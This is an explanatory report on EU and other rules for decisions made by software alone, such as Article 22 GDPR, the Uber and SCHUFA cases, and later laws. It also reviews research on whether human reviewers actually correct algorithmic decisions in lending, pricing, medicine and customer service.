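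Although Article 22 describes a right, the CJEU treats it as a prohibition in principle. A firm can therefore break the law even if the person never objects.

A firm may still let software decide if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. The GDPR's introductory text mentions fraud prevention as a purpose for which a law may authorise automated decisions, but a bank relying on this exception would still need to point to a law that allows the decision and protects the customer. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

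A firm that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU expects any law that authorises automated decisions to provide the same rights. Software can therefore act first, and an employee may become involved only if the person objects. If the software closes a customer's account, the customer might go several days without access to their wages before anyone looks at the case.

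### Five automated decisions

Courts have decided few cases about everyday commercial software, so the answers in this table are judgements about how Article 22 would probably apply.

| Decision by software alone | Does Article 22 apply? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Declining a card | Usually not | The customer can normally pay another way |
| Closing a bank account | Probably | The customer loses access to wages and bill payments |
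| Personalising a price | Usually not | The difference is normally small |
| Ranking a post | Usually not | The order of a feed seldom changes a viewer's circumstances |
| Trading shares | No | The decision is about shares, not a person |

The effect of a declined card depends on the customer's situation. Someone with a second card loses a few seconds, while a traveller whose only card stops working may be unable to pay for a hotel. In the traveller's case, the bank could argue that automation is necessary to perform its contract, because nobody can review card payments while the customer waits at the till.

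That argument is weaker for account closures. Suppose a bank stops 5,000 payments a day but closes only 20 accounts. Its staff could review all 20 before closing them, while the software holds suspicious payments.

On Instacart, the highest and lowest prices for a dozen eggs differed by 80 cents, far too little to count as a significant effect. Guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018 suggest that a personalised price could count if it were high enough to bar someone from a product or service. A surge fare that everyone on the same street corner would pay doesn't involve assessing the rider.

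Personalised pay is more likely to qualify, because people live on it. In April 2023, an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to explain how it used drivers' personal data and profiling in its dynamic pay and pricing system, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands Uber Ola found to violate drivers rights*.

PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) points out that software that only selects an advertisement generally falls outside Article 22. The same reasoning applies to most ranked posts, which the Digital Services Act regulates separately. But if a platform's software closed the account of someone who earned a living from their posts, the effect would be much more like losing a job.

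A trading algorithm may cause losses for whoever is on the other side of the trade, but it doesn't assess that person, so it falls under the rules on order limits and kill switches rather than Article 22. Article 22 could still cover a broker whose software refused to open an account for someone.

### When a score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German company, sells scores that predict whether people will repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA. When she asked about her score, SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said its clients made the actual decisions.

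The CJEU held that producing the score could be an automated decision, because lenders relied on it heavily. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant might not get an explanation, because SCHUFA wouldn't owe her one and the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

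Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that this conclusion depends on the German court's description of how lenders behave. Suppose one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score, while another reads their bank statements and refuses 60. The score probably decides the outcome at the first bank but not at the second. The CJEU didn't set a percentage, and a scoring company may not know how each client uses its scores.

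The reasoning could also apply to fraud. If a bank closed almost every account that an outside company's software labelled as a suspected mule account, that company might legally be the decision-maker, even though only the bank could close the accounts.

Authorities have since applied Article 22 to other credit checks. PPC Land reports that Austria's regulator ruled some automated credit scoring unlawful in September 2025, and that in August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

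### The right to an explanation

The right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who doesn't know the reasons for it. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's software had judged her credit inadequate. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

A court-appointed expert recommended that Dun & Bradstreet disclose its formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The CJEU's judgment instead entitles people to a simpler explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025),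 it must also enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

The court suggested that a company might satisfy this duty by explaining how different personal data would have changed the result. For example, the company could tell an applicant that she scored 46 when she needed 50, and that she would have scored 52 if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. She could then correct a wrong date, or argue that a recent move is poor evidence that she can't afford €10 a month.

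A company that considers some of this information a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. That decision is especially difficult for fraud systems. If a bank explains that it refused a £500 payment but would have approved one for £400, it helps an honest customer but also tells a thief where the threshold is.

The court didn't decide how serious an effect must be for Article 22 to apply, or whether losing a €10 phone contract is serious enough. It strengthened the duty to explain only for decisions that already fall within the article.

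### Was the review real?

Uber removed four drivers, three in the UK and one in Portugal, for alleged fraud. It argued that its risk team in Kraków had investigated every case. A lower court accepted that people had been involved, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. According to Fountain Court, a barristers' chambers with a member who advised the drivers' lawyer, the appeal judges found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

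WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that nobody at Uber had given the drivers a hearing. The judges also had no example of the risk team contacting a driver after a temporary block and using the conversation to decide whether to close the account. Under the judges' approach, a company has to show what its reviewers did, not just that it employed them.

Three of the four drivers proved that Uber had wrongly refused their requests for information, according to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. The appeal court also rejected the argument by Uber and its rival Ola that explaining how they detected fraud would expose trade secrets and help drivers avoid detection. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that a further court ruling in October 2023 ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply.

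In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger fine, €824,990,000, on Uber for automated deactivations between 2018 and 2022 and for failing to inform drivers about them properly. CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the Dutch authority found no human intervention at all. Software had suspended drivers temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low ratings. The authority considered even temporary suspensions significant because suspended drivers couldn't earn money from Uber. A bank that freezes an account would also have difficulty arguing that the effect is minor.

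Uber disputes the findings and has appealed. It says it never automated permanent deactivations, suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and it deactivated only 126 European drivers for low ratings in 2021, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The last figure covers only one year and excludes drivers suspended for suspected fraud, so it doesn't show how many people lost income. The fine was about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, and the maximum is 4%.

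### Newer rules

Lawmakers have since chosen several different ways of involving people:

| Rule | Must a person decide first? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Usually not | In force |
| California's rules on automated decision technology | No, but people can generally opt out or appeal | Existing users must comply by 1 January 2027 |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Yes, to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account | Deadline for national laws passed on 2 December |
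| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No, but people must be able to oversee the system | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for the uses discussed here |

#### The UK

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new articles. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* confirms that these now apply in the UK, while the original Article 22 remains in force in the EU.

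The change lets firms use software alone to make most significant decisions, even if the person hasn't consented and automation isn't necessary for a contract. The firm must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

As amended, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data. A bank's fraud model could fall under these limits if it inferred someone's religion or health from payments to a church or clinic.

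The 2025 act also created an easier legal basis for using personal data for certain purposes, including crime prevention. A firm that relies on this basis cannot leave a significant decision to software alone. A bank could use this basis to flag a suspicious account, but it would need either a person involved in the decision or another legal basis to close the account.

UK law now defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers can specify which kinds of involvement count. In its guidance, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, expects reviewers to play an active part, consider all the relevant information, and have the authority and competence to reject the software's recommendation. The Dutch regulator proposed a similar standard in 2025, and added that reviewers must use their authority when a case warrants it.

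The EU may also relax its rule. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which firms may automate decisions. PPC Land reports that a firm could then automate a decision even if a person could have made it. This would help the bank that closes 20 accounts a day, because automation could count as necessary even though its staff could review all 20. The proposal was not yet law in August 2026.

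#### California

California's privacy regulator limits its rules to decisions about financial services, housing, education, work, pay and healthcare. The rules would probably cover a closed bank account and a driver's pay, but not grocery prices, advertisements or the order of posts in a feed.

Firms must notify people before using the technology and explain on request how they used it. They must generally let people opt out, but can often instead offer an appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision.

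These duties apply only if technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Under California's rules, a firm is exempt from them if its reviewer knows how to interpret the output, examines it together with other relevant information and can change the decision. The rules describe a proper review in more detail than Article 22 does.

#### Platform work

The EU's Platform Work Directive protects people who find work through apps, including the self-employed. A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account, even if the worker consents to an automated decision. The platform must also give written reasons and answer a request for review within two weeks. A worker's ability to use these rights may depend on whether their country met the December deadline for putting the directive into national law.

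This rule would prevent software from suddenly cutting off a driver's income. But if software detected at 2 a.m. that a driver was charging for fake trips, the platform would have to either pay someone to review cases overnight or leave the account open until morning.

#### The AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act regulates the design of AI systems and doesn't give individuals a right to contest decisions. Companies that supply high-risk systems must build them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to recognise when they are relying on the software too much. Organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Overseers don't have to approve each decision, so a human on the loop may be enough.

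The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to delay it. It covers only the uses listed in the act, which include assessing a person's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance for individuals, and managing workers. Ordinary personalised prices and social media feeds are not on the list.

The entry on creditworthiness expressly excludes systems that detect financial fraud. This spares banks extra requirements on tools that protect customers, but these tools can also cut honest people off from their money. Article 22 would probably still apply if software alone closed a customer's account.

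The fraud exclusion may not help Uber, because it belongs to the entry on credit. Software that ends drivers' contracts would probably fall under the entry on managing workers, even if the reason was suspected fraud.

Trading algorithms fall outside the list because lawmakers aimed it at risks to people's health, safety and rights, and because existing financial rules already cover trading. ESMA notes that transparency duties could still apply to an AI trading system that interacts directly with people. For example, a broker might have to tell customers that they are placing orders through a chatbot.

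### Protection or token review?

Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* connects Article 22 with human dignity, on the principle that nobody should become the mere object of a machine's decision. Human review also has a practical use, because a person can consider facts that the software may not have had. Uber's software, for example, flagged some drivers on suspicion of taking unnecessary detours to raise fares. A driver who could speak to somebody might be able to show that the police had closed the road.

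However, a right to object helps only people who know they have it. In a survey published by the Dutch authority in April 2026, nearly two in five residents didn't know they could ask for human intervention. A firm that reviews decisions only when customers complain could therefore miss many of its mistakes.

Critics can also argue that Article 22 encourages firms to add a person as cheaply as possible. Suppose a platform suspends 900 accounts a day. One employee who spends 30 seconds on each case can review them all in seven and a half hours. At ten minutes per case, the same work would take 20 employees. If a court accepted both kinds of review as meaningful, the platform could use the faster one to avoid the same legal duties at a twentieth of the cost.

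The Amsterdam ruling makes this strategy riskier, because the judges looked for evidence of what the reviewers had done. But the drivers had to sue and then appeal to get that result. Outsiders seldom know how long a reviewer spent on a case or how often the reviewer disagreed with the software. Regulators could ask firms to record both.

Even genuine human review can leave people with fewer rights. Once a person has a meaningful part in the decision, Article 22 no longer applies, and the customer loses the specific right to contest the outcome and the related right to an explanation. A customer wrongly refused by a conscientious employee may therefore have less protection than one refused by software. A driver loses the same income whether software makes a decision or only supports a person's, so the Platform Work Directive handles this better by requiring written reasons and a review in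 both cases.

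## Do human reviewers correct automated decisions?

Human reviewers correct some automated decisions, but they can check only a tiny share of those a large system makes. They also accept many of its mistakes and sometimes overrule it when it is right. Field studies in firms suggest that people help most when they have information the software lacks and time to act on it.

### How much can people check?

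Suppose a firm's software makes ten million decisions a day, and 100 reviewers each handle 200 cases. They see 20,000 decisions, or 0.2% of the total, and spend less than two and a half minutes on each. If 1 decision in 10,000 is wrong, the software makes 1,000 mistakes a day. If the reviewed cases are chosen at random, they would include two of those mistakes on average, so even perfect reviewers would leave about 998 uncorrected.

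People tend to review a smaller share of decisions as automation grows. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* gives the example of an insurer whose output rises from 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000, while the share it reviews falls from 10% to 5%. The number of reviews still rises from 100 a week to 250, so the same staff would have 40% as much time for each one.

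Some firms save time by approving decisions in batches. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes how the online fashion retailer Zalando handles discounts that its category managers propose in place of the algorithm's. A second manager approves or rejects them in batches that can contain thousands of products, and checks only whether the overall level of discount suits the country. The second manager can therefore approve a price without ever looking at it.

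### Accepting the software's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this bias can lead people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems that a system fails to flag.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of which came with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Wrong suggestions cut inexperienced readers' share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced readers' share fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

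Other experiments have found much less automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made errors attributable to it in about 7% of cases, and were generally reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their initial assessments. Forming their own view first may have protected them. A firm could copy this by hiding the software's answer until the reviewer has decided, although that takes longer. Time pressure didn't make automation bias more frequent in the experiment, but appeared to make it more severe.

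Better software can also make reviewers less careful. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that people have less reason to pay attention as an AI improves, so a more accurate AI can produce worse results overall. Suppose a careful check takes effort that a reviewer values at £2, catches 80% of mistakes and earns the reviewer £50 for each one caught. If the software is wrong 10% of the time, a check earns £4 on average, so the reviewer checks and 2% of decisions remain wrong. If the software is wrong only 3% of the time, a check earns £1.20 on average, so the reviewer stops checking and 3% of decisions remain wrong.

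### Overruling good decisions

The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, an unwarranted distrust of software. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice.

Experts may also give an algorithm's output little weight. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a college admissions experiment in which two models placed 73% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Reviewers saw the score from one model, chosen at random, and their decisions barely changed with the score they saw. This protected applicants from an arbitrary difference between models, but it suggests that the scores contributed little.

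In a yes-or-no decision where both kinds of error are equally harmful, overrides improve results only if the software was wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. If the software is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who overrides 100 cases at random corrects about 5 errors and makes about 95 correct decisions wrong. For overrides to help, the reviewer must pick out cases in which the software is more than ten times as likely as usual to be wrong.

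*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* reports that merchants at a car parts retailer reduced profitability by 5.77% when they overrode a data-driven tool. Their changes hurt with mature and declining products but helped with products whose sales were still growing. The tool may have had little useful history for those growing products.

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) found that merchants at a spare parts chain raised profitability by 4.92% when they could adjust the demand forecasts used by an inventory algorithm. This is consistent with the advice to hotel managers to correct the forecast rather than the price. But the two experiments may have differed in other ways, so they do not prove that changing the input is better.

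#### Two experiments at Zalando

Zalando's algorithm sets prices by default, but category managers can impose a larger discount. They know about fashion trends that the data may not yet show. They also apply the same discount in every country, whereas the algorithm sets prices country by country.

Huelden and colleagues tested these overrides by blocking some at random without telling the managers. The first experiment covered about 33,000 products and included only the worse half of the overrides, as ranked using the firm's own forecasts. Blocking them raised prices by 30%, cut revenue by 60% and increased profit by 237%. The percentage increase in profit is so large partly because some of these products would otherwise have lost money, which made the baseline profit small.

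The second experiment covered 650,000 products and blocked every override in the treated group. Among products with a proposed override, revenue fell by 38%, but profit did not change significantly. Blocking the overrides that were forecast to do better reduced profit, so the managers' knowledge was valuable for some products. A firm could use such forecasts to decide which overrides to accept. Both experiments lasted about two weeks, which may be too short to capture the bigger discounts a retailer might eventually need to clear fashion stock.

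#### Correct for whom?

These studies count an override as a mistake if it reduces the firm's profit. Zalando's customers might not consider the overrides blocked in the first experiment mistakes, because those overrides would have given them lower prices. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which people could choose whether to use a pricing algorithm and whether to keep control of it. Their choices greatly reduced the algorithm's potential to raise market prices, and sometimes reversed it.

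Reviewers may also disagree with the objective itself. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, asked participants to lend money using an AI's predictions of default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised female or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. An employer that pays reviewers according to the software's objective therefore gives them a reason to avoid information about what that objective leaves out.

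### People, software or both?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone.

The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, adding the AI produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone. When the AI outperformed people, adding people produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One set of experiments used the same procedure and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

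| Task | People alone | AI alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Participants knew enough about birds to choose well between their own answer and the AI's, but were hardly better than chance at spotting fake reviews.

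The researchers have since built an automated version of their analysis, in which AI agents find papers and extract the results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) reported 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI still outperformed people alone, by 0.53, and still fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

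Experiments that divided the work between people and AI had better results than those that did not. This supports giving reviewers a separate job, such as calling a customer, instead of asking them to repeat the software's calculation. But the researchers warn that such comparisons do not establish that dividing the work caused the better results.

Average performance is also an incomplete test of oversight, because firms often use oversight to prevent rare disasters. Suppose reviewers lose a firm £1,000 every working day by making good decisions worse, but prevent one £5 million loss every ten years. At 250 working days a year, they cost the firm £2.5 million over the decade and save it £5 million, yet they would look harmful in almost any short experiment.

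### When people add value

#### They know something the model doesn't

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. An AI uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to approve a loan and on what terms. A loan officer then interviews the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

On average, the officers' changes made approved loans more profitable than the AI's terms would have. The officers added more value when they recorded information such as whether relatives would support the borrower or why a lawsuit had arisen. They added less when they came from the borrower's home town, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or worked at peak hours. The calculation covers only approved loans, so it doesn't show whether the officers were right to reject other applications.

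*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found something similar among radiologists. Contextual information improved their performance, but AI predictions, on average, did not.

Complexity alone is not a reason to involve a person in a decision. In *Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment on car loans, algorithmic decisions produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human ones. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on complex ones. The car lenders' staff made their own decisions from much the same facts as the algorithm, whereas the Chinese loan officers had the AI's analysis and could add to it.

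People can also help when conditions change faster than a model can learn. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2026) compares automated and human approvals of millions of US car loans before and after the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The models had learned from a period without such a shock, and default rates on loans approved automatically rose relative to those on loans that people had reviewed, especially among high-risk borrowers.

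#### They act early enough

In August 2024, Alibaba ran an experiment with 647 customer service workers on its shopping site Taobao. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 680,676 chats from it. Some workers served customers themselves while also supervising an AI agent that handled other customers' standard enquiries. They could take over from the agent at any time, and monitoring software alerted them when a chat was going badly.

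The table compares three kinds of takeover with similar chats that people handled from the start. Customers gave ratings from one to five.

| Reason for takeover | Chat length | Rating | Customers who contacted Taobao again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a problem beyond the AI's ability | 19% longer | No significant change | No significant change |
| Software detected a frustrated customer | 41% longer | 0.93 lower | Up 6 percentage points |
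| Worker decided to step in | 10% longer | 0.52 lower | Down 3 percentage points, but uncertain |

Workers usually reached frustrated customers late in the chat, and then replied more slowly, wrote fewer messages and proposed fewer solutions, perhaps because they thought it was too late to win the customer back. Stepping in earlier had better results, although workers may have chosen chats that were easier to rescue. Ratings also fell by 0.86 when no worker took over, even though those customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem, so ratings probably fell partly because customers disliked talking to the AI.

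Workers started only about a fifth of the takeovers themselves, and software alerts prompted the rest. Workers were often busy with several other customers, so effective supervision depended heavily on the alerts.

#### They can recognise an error and learn from it

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which loan evaluators working with an algorithm outperformed both people alone and the algorithm alone. Lu told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026) that the gains came from a small number of corrections, and that too much disagreement made decisions worse. Some evaluators could see the main factors behind each recommendation. When these factors seemed to contradict one another, evaluators disagreed with the algorithm more often and were more likely to be right. They rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more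 bad ones.

Reviewers need to know how their decisions turned out to improve, but there is little evidence on the effect of such feedback in firms. The closest evidence comes from the Chinese lender, which began to include default rates in its evaluations of loan officers in July 2024. Officers then made better use of what they learned in interviews, and pressure to approve loans harmed their decisions less, but tiredness and distrust of the AI harmed them more. The company changed the policy for everyone at once, so something else may have contributed to these results.

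According to CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), a manager who overrides a price also changes the sales data from which the algorithm learns. If a manager always discounts coats in October, the algorithm gets no data on how they would have sold at full price.

### Who takes the blame?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) reviewed 41 policies, 23 of them laws or proposed laws. He concludes that most research contradicts the policies' assumption that people can oversee algorithms reliably. The policies therefore make faulty systems look safe and let agencies and suppliers shift blame to front-line staff. Green would require an agency to publish evidence that its form of oversight works, and to obtain public approval before using the algorithm.

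The newer lending studies show that people can sometimes improve on a good algorithm, so Green's first conclusion looks too broad. But human discretion raised profits at one firm and lowered them at another, which seems to strengthen his case for requiring evidence. A company could collect such evidence by adding 100 known mistakes to its reviewers' normal work and counting how many they catch.

Whether reviewers correct automated decisions matters because customers' trust in a decision depends partly on whether a human is involved. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) reports a field experiment at a European savings bank in which giving a banker the final say over AI investment advice didn't reduce its quality, and customers followed the advice more closely. That is useful if the advice is good, but customers might trust a banker who approved everything just as much.

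*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how, when an automated system fails, the nearest person can take the blame even though they had little control over the system. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off emergency pumps, because they thought there was too much water in the system. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so they inferred it from a tank that stayed full. Managers had also not fixed a recurring problem with clogged filters. Early news reports nevertheless blamed human error.

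Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Prosecutors later decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

In the commercial cases described earlier, regulators mostly penalised firms rather than employees. Regulators fined Citigroup after a trader overrode hundreds of warnings, and the SEC penalised Knight Capital after a technician missed a server. The Dutch authority fined Uber, rather than its reviewers, for how it suspended drivers. Financial and data protection rules place most duties on firms, which makes it harder for a firm to avoid a penalty by blaming an employee.

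Elish's idea therefore explains public and criminal blame better than it explains regulatory fines. But these cases reached a regulator and had serious consequences, so they provide little evidence of how often firms discipline or dismiss someone after an ordinary mistake. At Alibaba, workers who supervised AI chats remained responsible for completing them, although their pay for those chats did not depend on quality.

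An operator who had clear information, enough time and the authority to stop the system can fairly bear some responsibility, so not every operator who gets blamed is a moral crumple zone. The Citigroup trader typed the wrong figure but then checked it on a screen that displayed misleading data, which makes this an intermediate case.

### Other ways to find mistakes

A firm can have reviewers check individual decisions before they take effect. It can also audit a random sample of decisions, compare customers with a holdout group that the software treats differently, set automatic limits, or wait for people to appeal.

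| Method | What it does well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Review of single decisions | Adds facts about a particular case before harm occurs | Nearly all decisions in a large system |
| Random audit | Estimates how common an error is, including errors nobody complains about | Very rare errors, and those an auditor can't recognise |
| Holdout group | Measures the effect of a whole policy on prices, use or wellbeing | Severe harm to very few people |
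| Automatic limit | Checks every decision at once | Harm that nobody anticipated or can measure |
| Appeal | Brings in the affected person's own knowledge | Harm that people don't notice or don't contest |

#### Random audits

If an error affects 1 decision in 10,000, the chance that a random sample of 20,000 contains at least one example is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^20,000 ≈ 86%

This is the number of cases that the 100 reviewers in the first example handle in a day. They would find only about two of the day's 1,000 errors, so the audit is almost useless for correcting individual decisions. But if both errors have the same cause and engineers fix it, the firm prevents 1,000 errors every day.

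The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every error. If they notice only half, the chance of finding at least one drops to 63%. If they notice one in five, it drops to 33%. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings at roughly that rate after wrong suggestions. Where possible, auditors should therefore judge cases without seeing the software's decision.

Finding two errors also gives only a rough estimate of the error rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 80,000 to 1 in 2,800. A larger sample would narrow this range, and so might a better choice of cases. Suppose the errors affect only the 1% of customers who have recently moved house. The error rate among them is then 1 in 100, so a sample of just 300 such customers has a 95% chance of including an error.

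The US lending platform LendingClub verified some borrowers at random, even when its rules did not require a review. Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026), in *Second Opinions*, compared these borrowers with others who had identical credit profiles. Reviewers set higher interest rates, and their adjustments helped predict who would default, even after accounting for the algorithm's predictions. The higher rates may also partly reflect excessive caution, which a firm would miss if it checked only for defaults.

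#### Holdouts and limits

An auditor who examines one price may see nothing wrong with it. If a company keeps some customers on its old pricing system as a holdout, it can find that customers on the new system pay 5% more. But this method compares averages, so like the experiments on live feeds, it can miss serious harm to a few people.

Automatic limits work best for errors that a firm can describe in advance. Zalando limits how far its algorithm can change a price from one week to the next and how large a discount it can offer. These limits apply to every product without anyone's attention, but they would not prevent a permitted discount that was a poor response to a new fashion.

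#### Appeals

People who appeal often have a good case. Economy for Everyone's *AI and Claims & Eligibility Systems* cites figures from KFF, a US health research organisation, on private Medicare insurers' refusals to approve treatment. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of refusals, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded. Not all the refusals were automated, but the figures show that an appeals system can miss many wrong refusals when few people appeal.

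Of every 1,000 refusals, people challenged 115 and got about 93 overturned. The people who did not challenge the other 885 may have had weaker cases, but if a quarter of them would have won, about 221 more refusals were wrong, over twice the number that appeals corrected.

Those patients at least knew about the refusal. An Instacart shopper who paid $4.79 for eggs couldn't see that someone else had paid $3.99. A social media user doesn't know which posts a different ranking would have shown, and someone whose post gets little attention can't easily tell whether the software ranked it low or readers weren't interested. People also have no reason to appeal against a mistake in their favour, such as a fraudulent payment that a bank approves.

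Even a visible harm may be too small for anyone to contest. If software overcharges a million customers by 50p each, they lose £500,000 in total, but hardly any of them would spend half an hour on a complaint. A low number of appeals is therefore poor evidence that a system works well.

The firm with 100 reviewers could assign 20 of them to random audits, which would cover 20,000 decisions in five days and give the same 86% chance of finding the error. The other 80 could handle appeals and cases where talking to the customer might change the decision.
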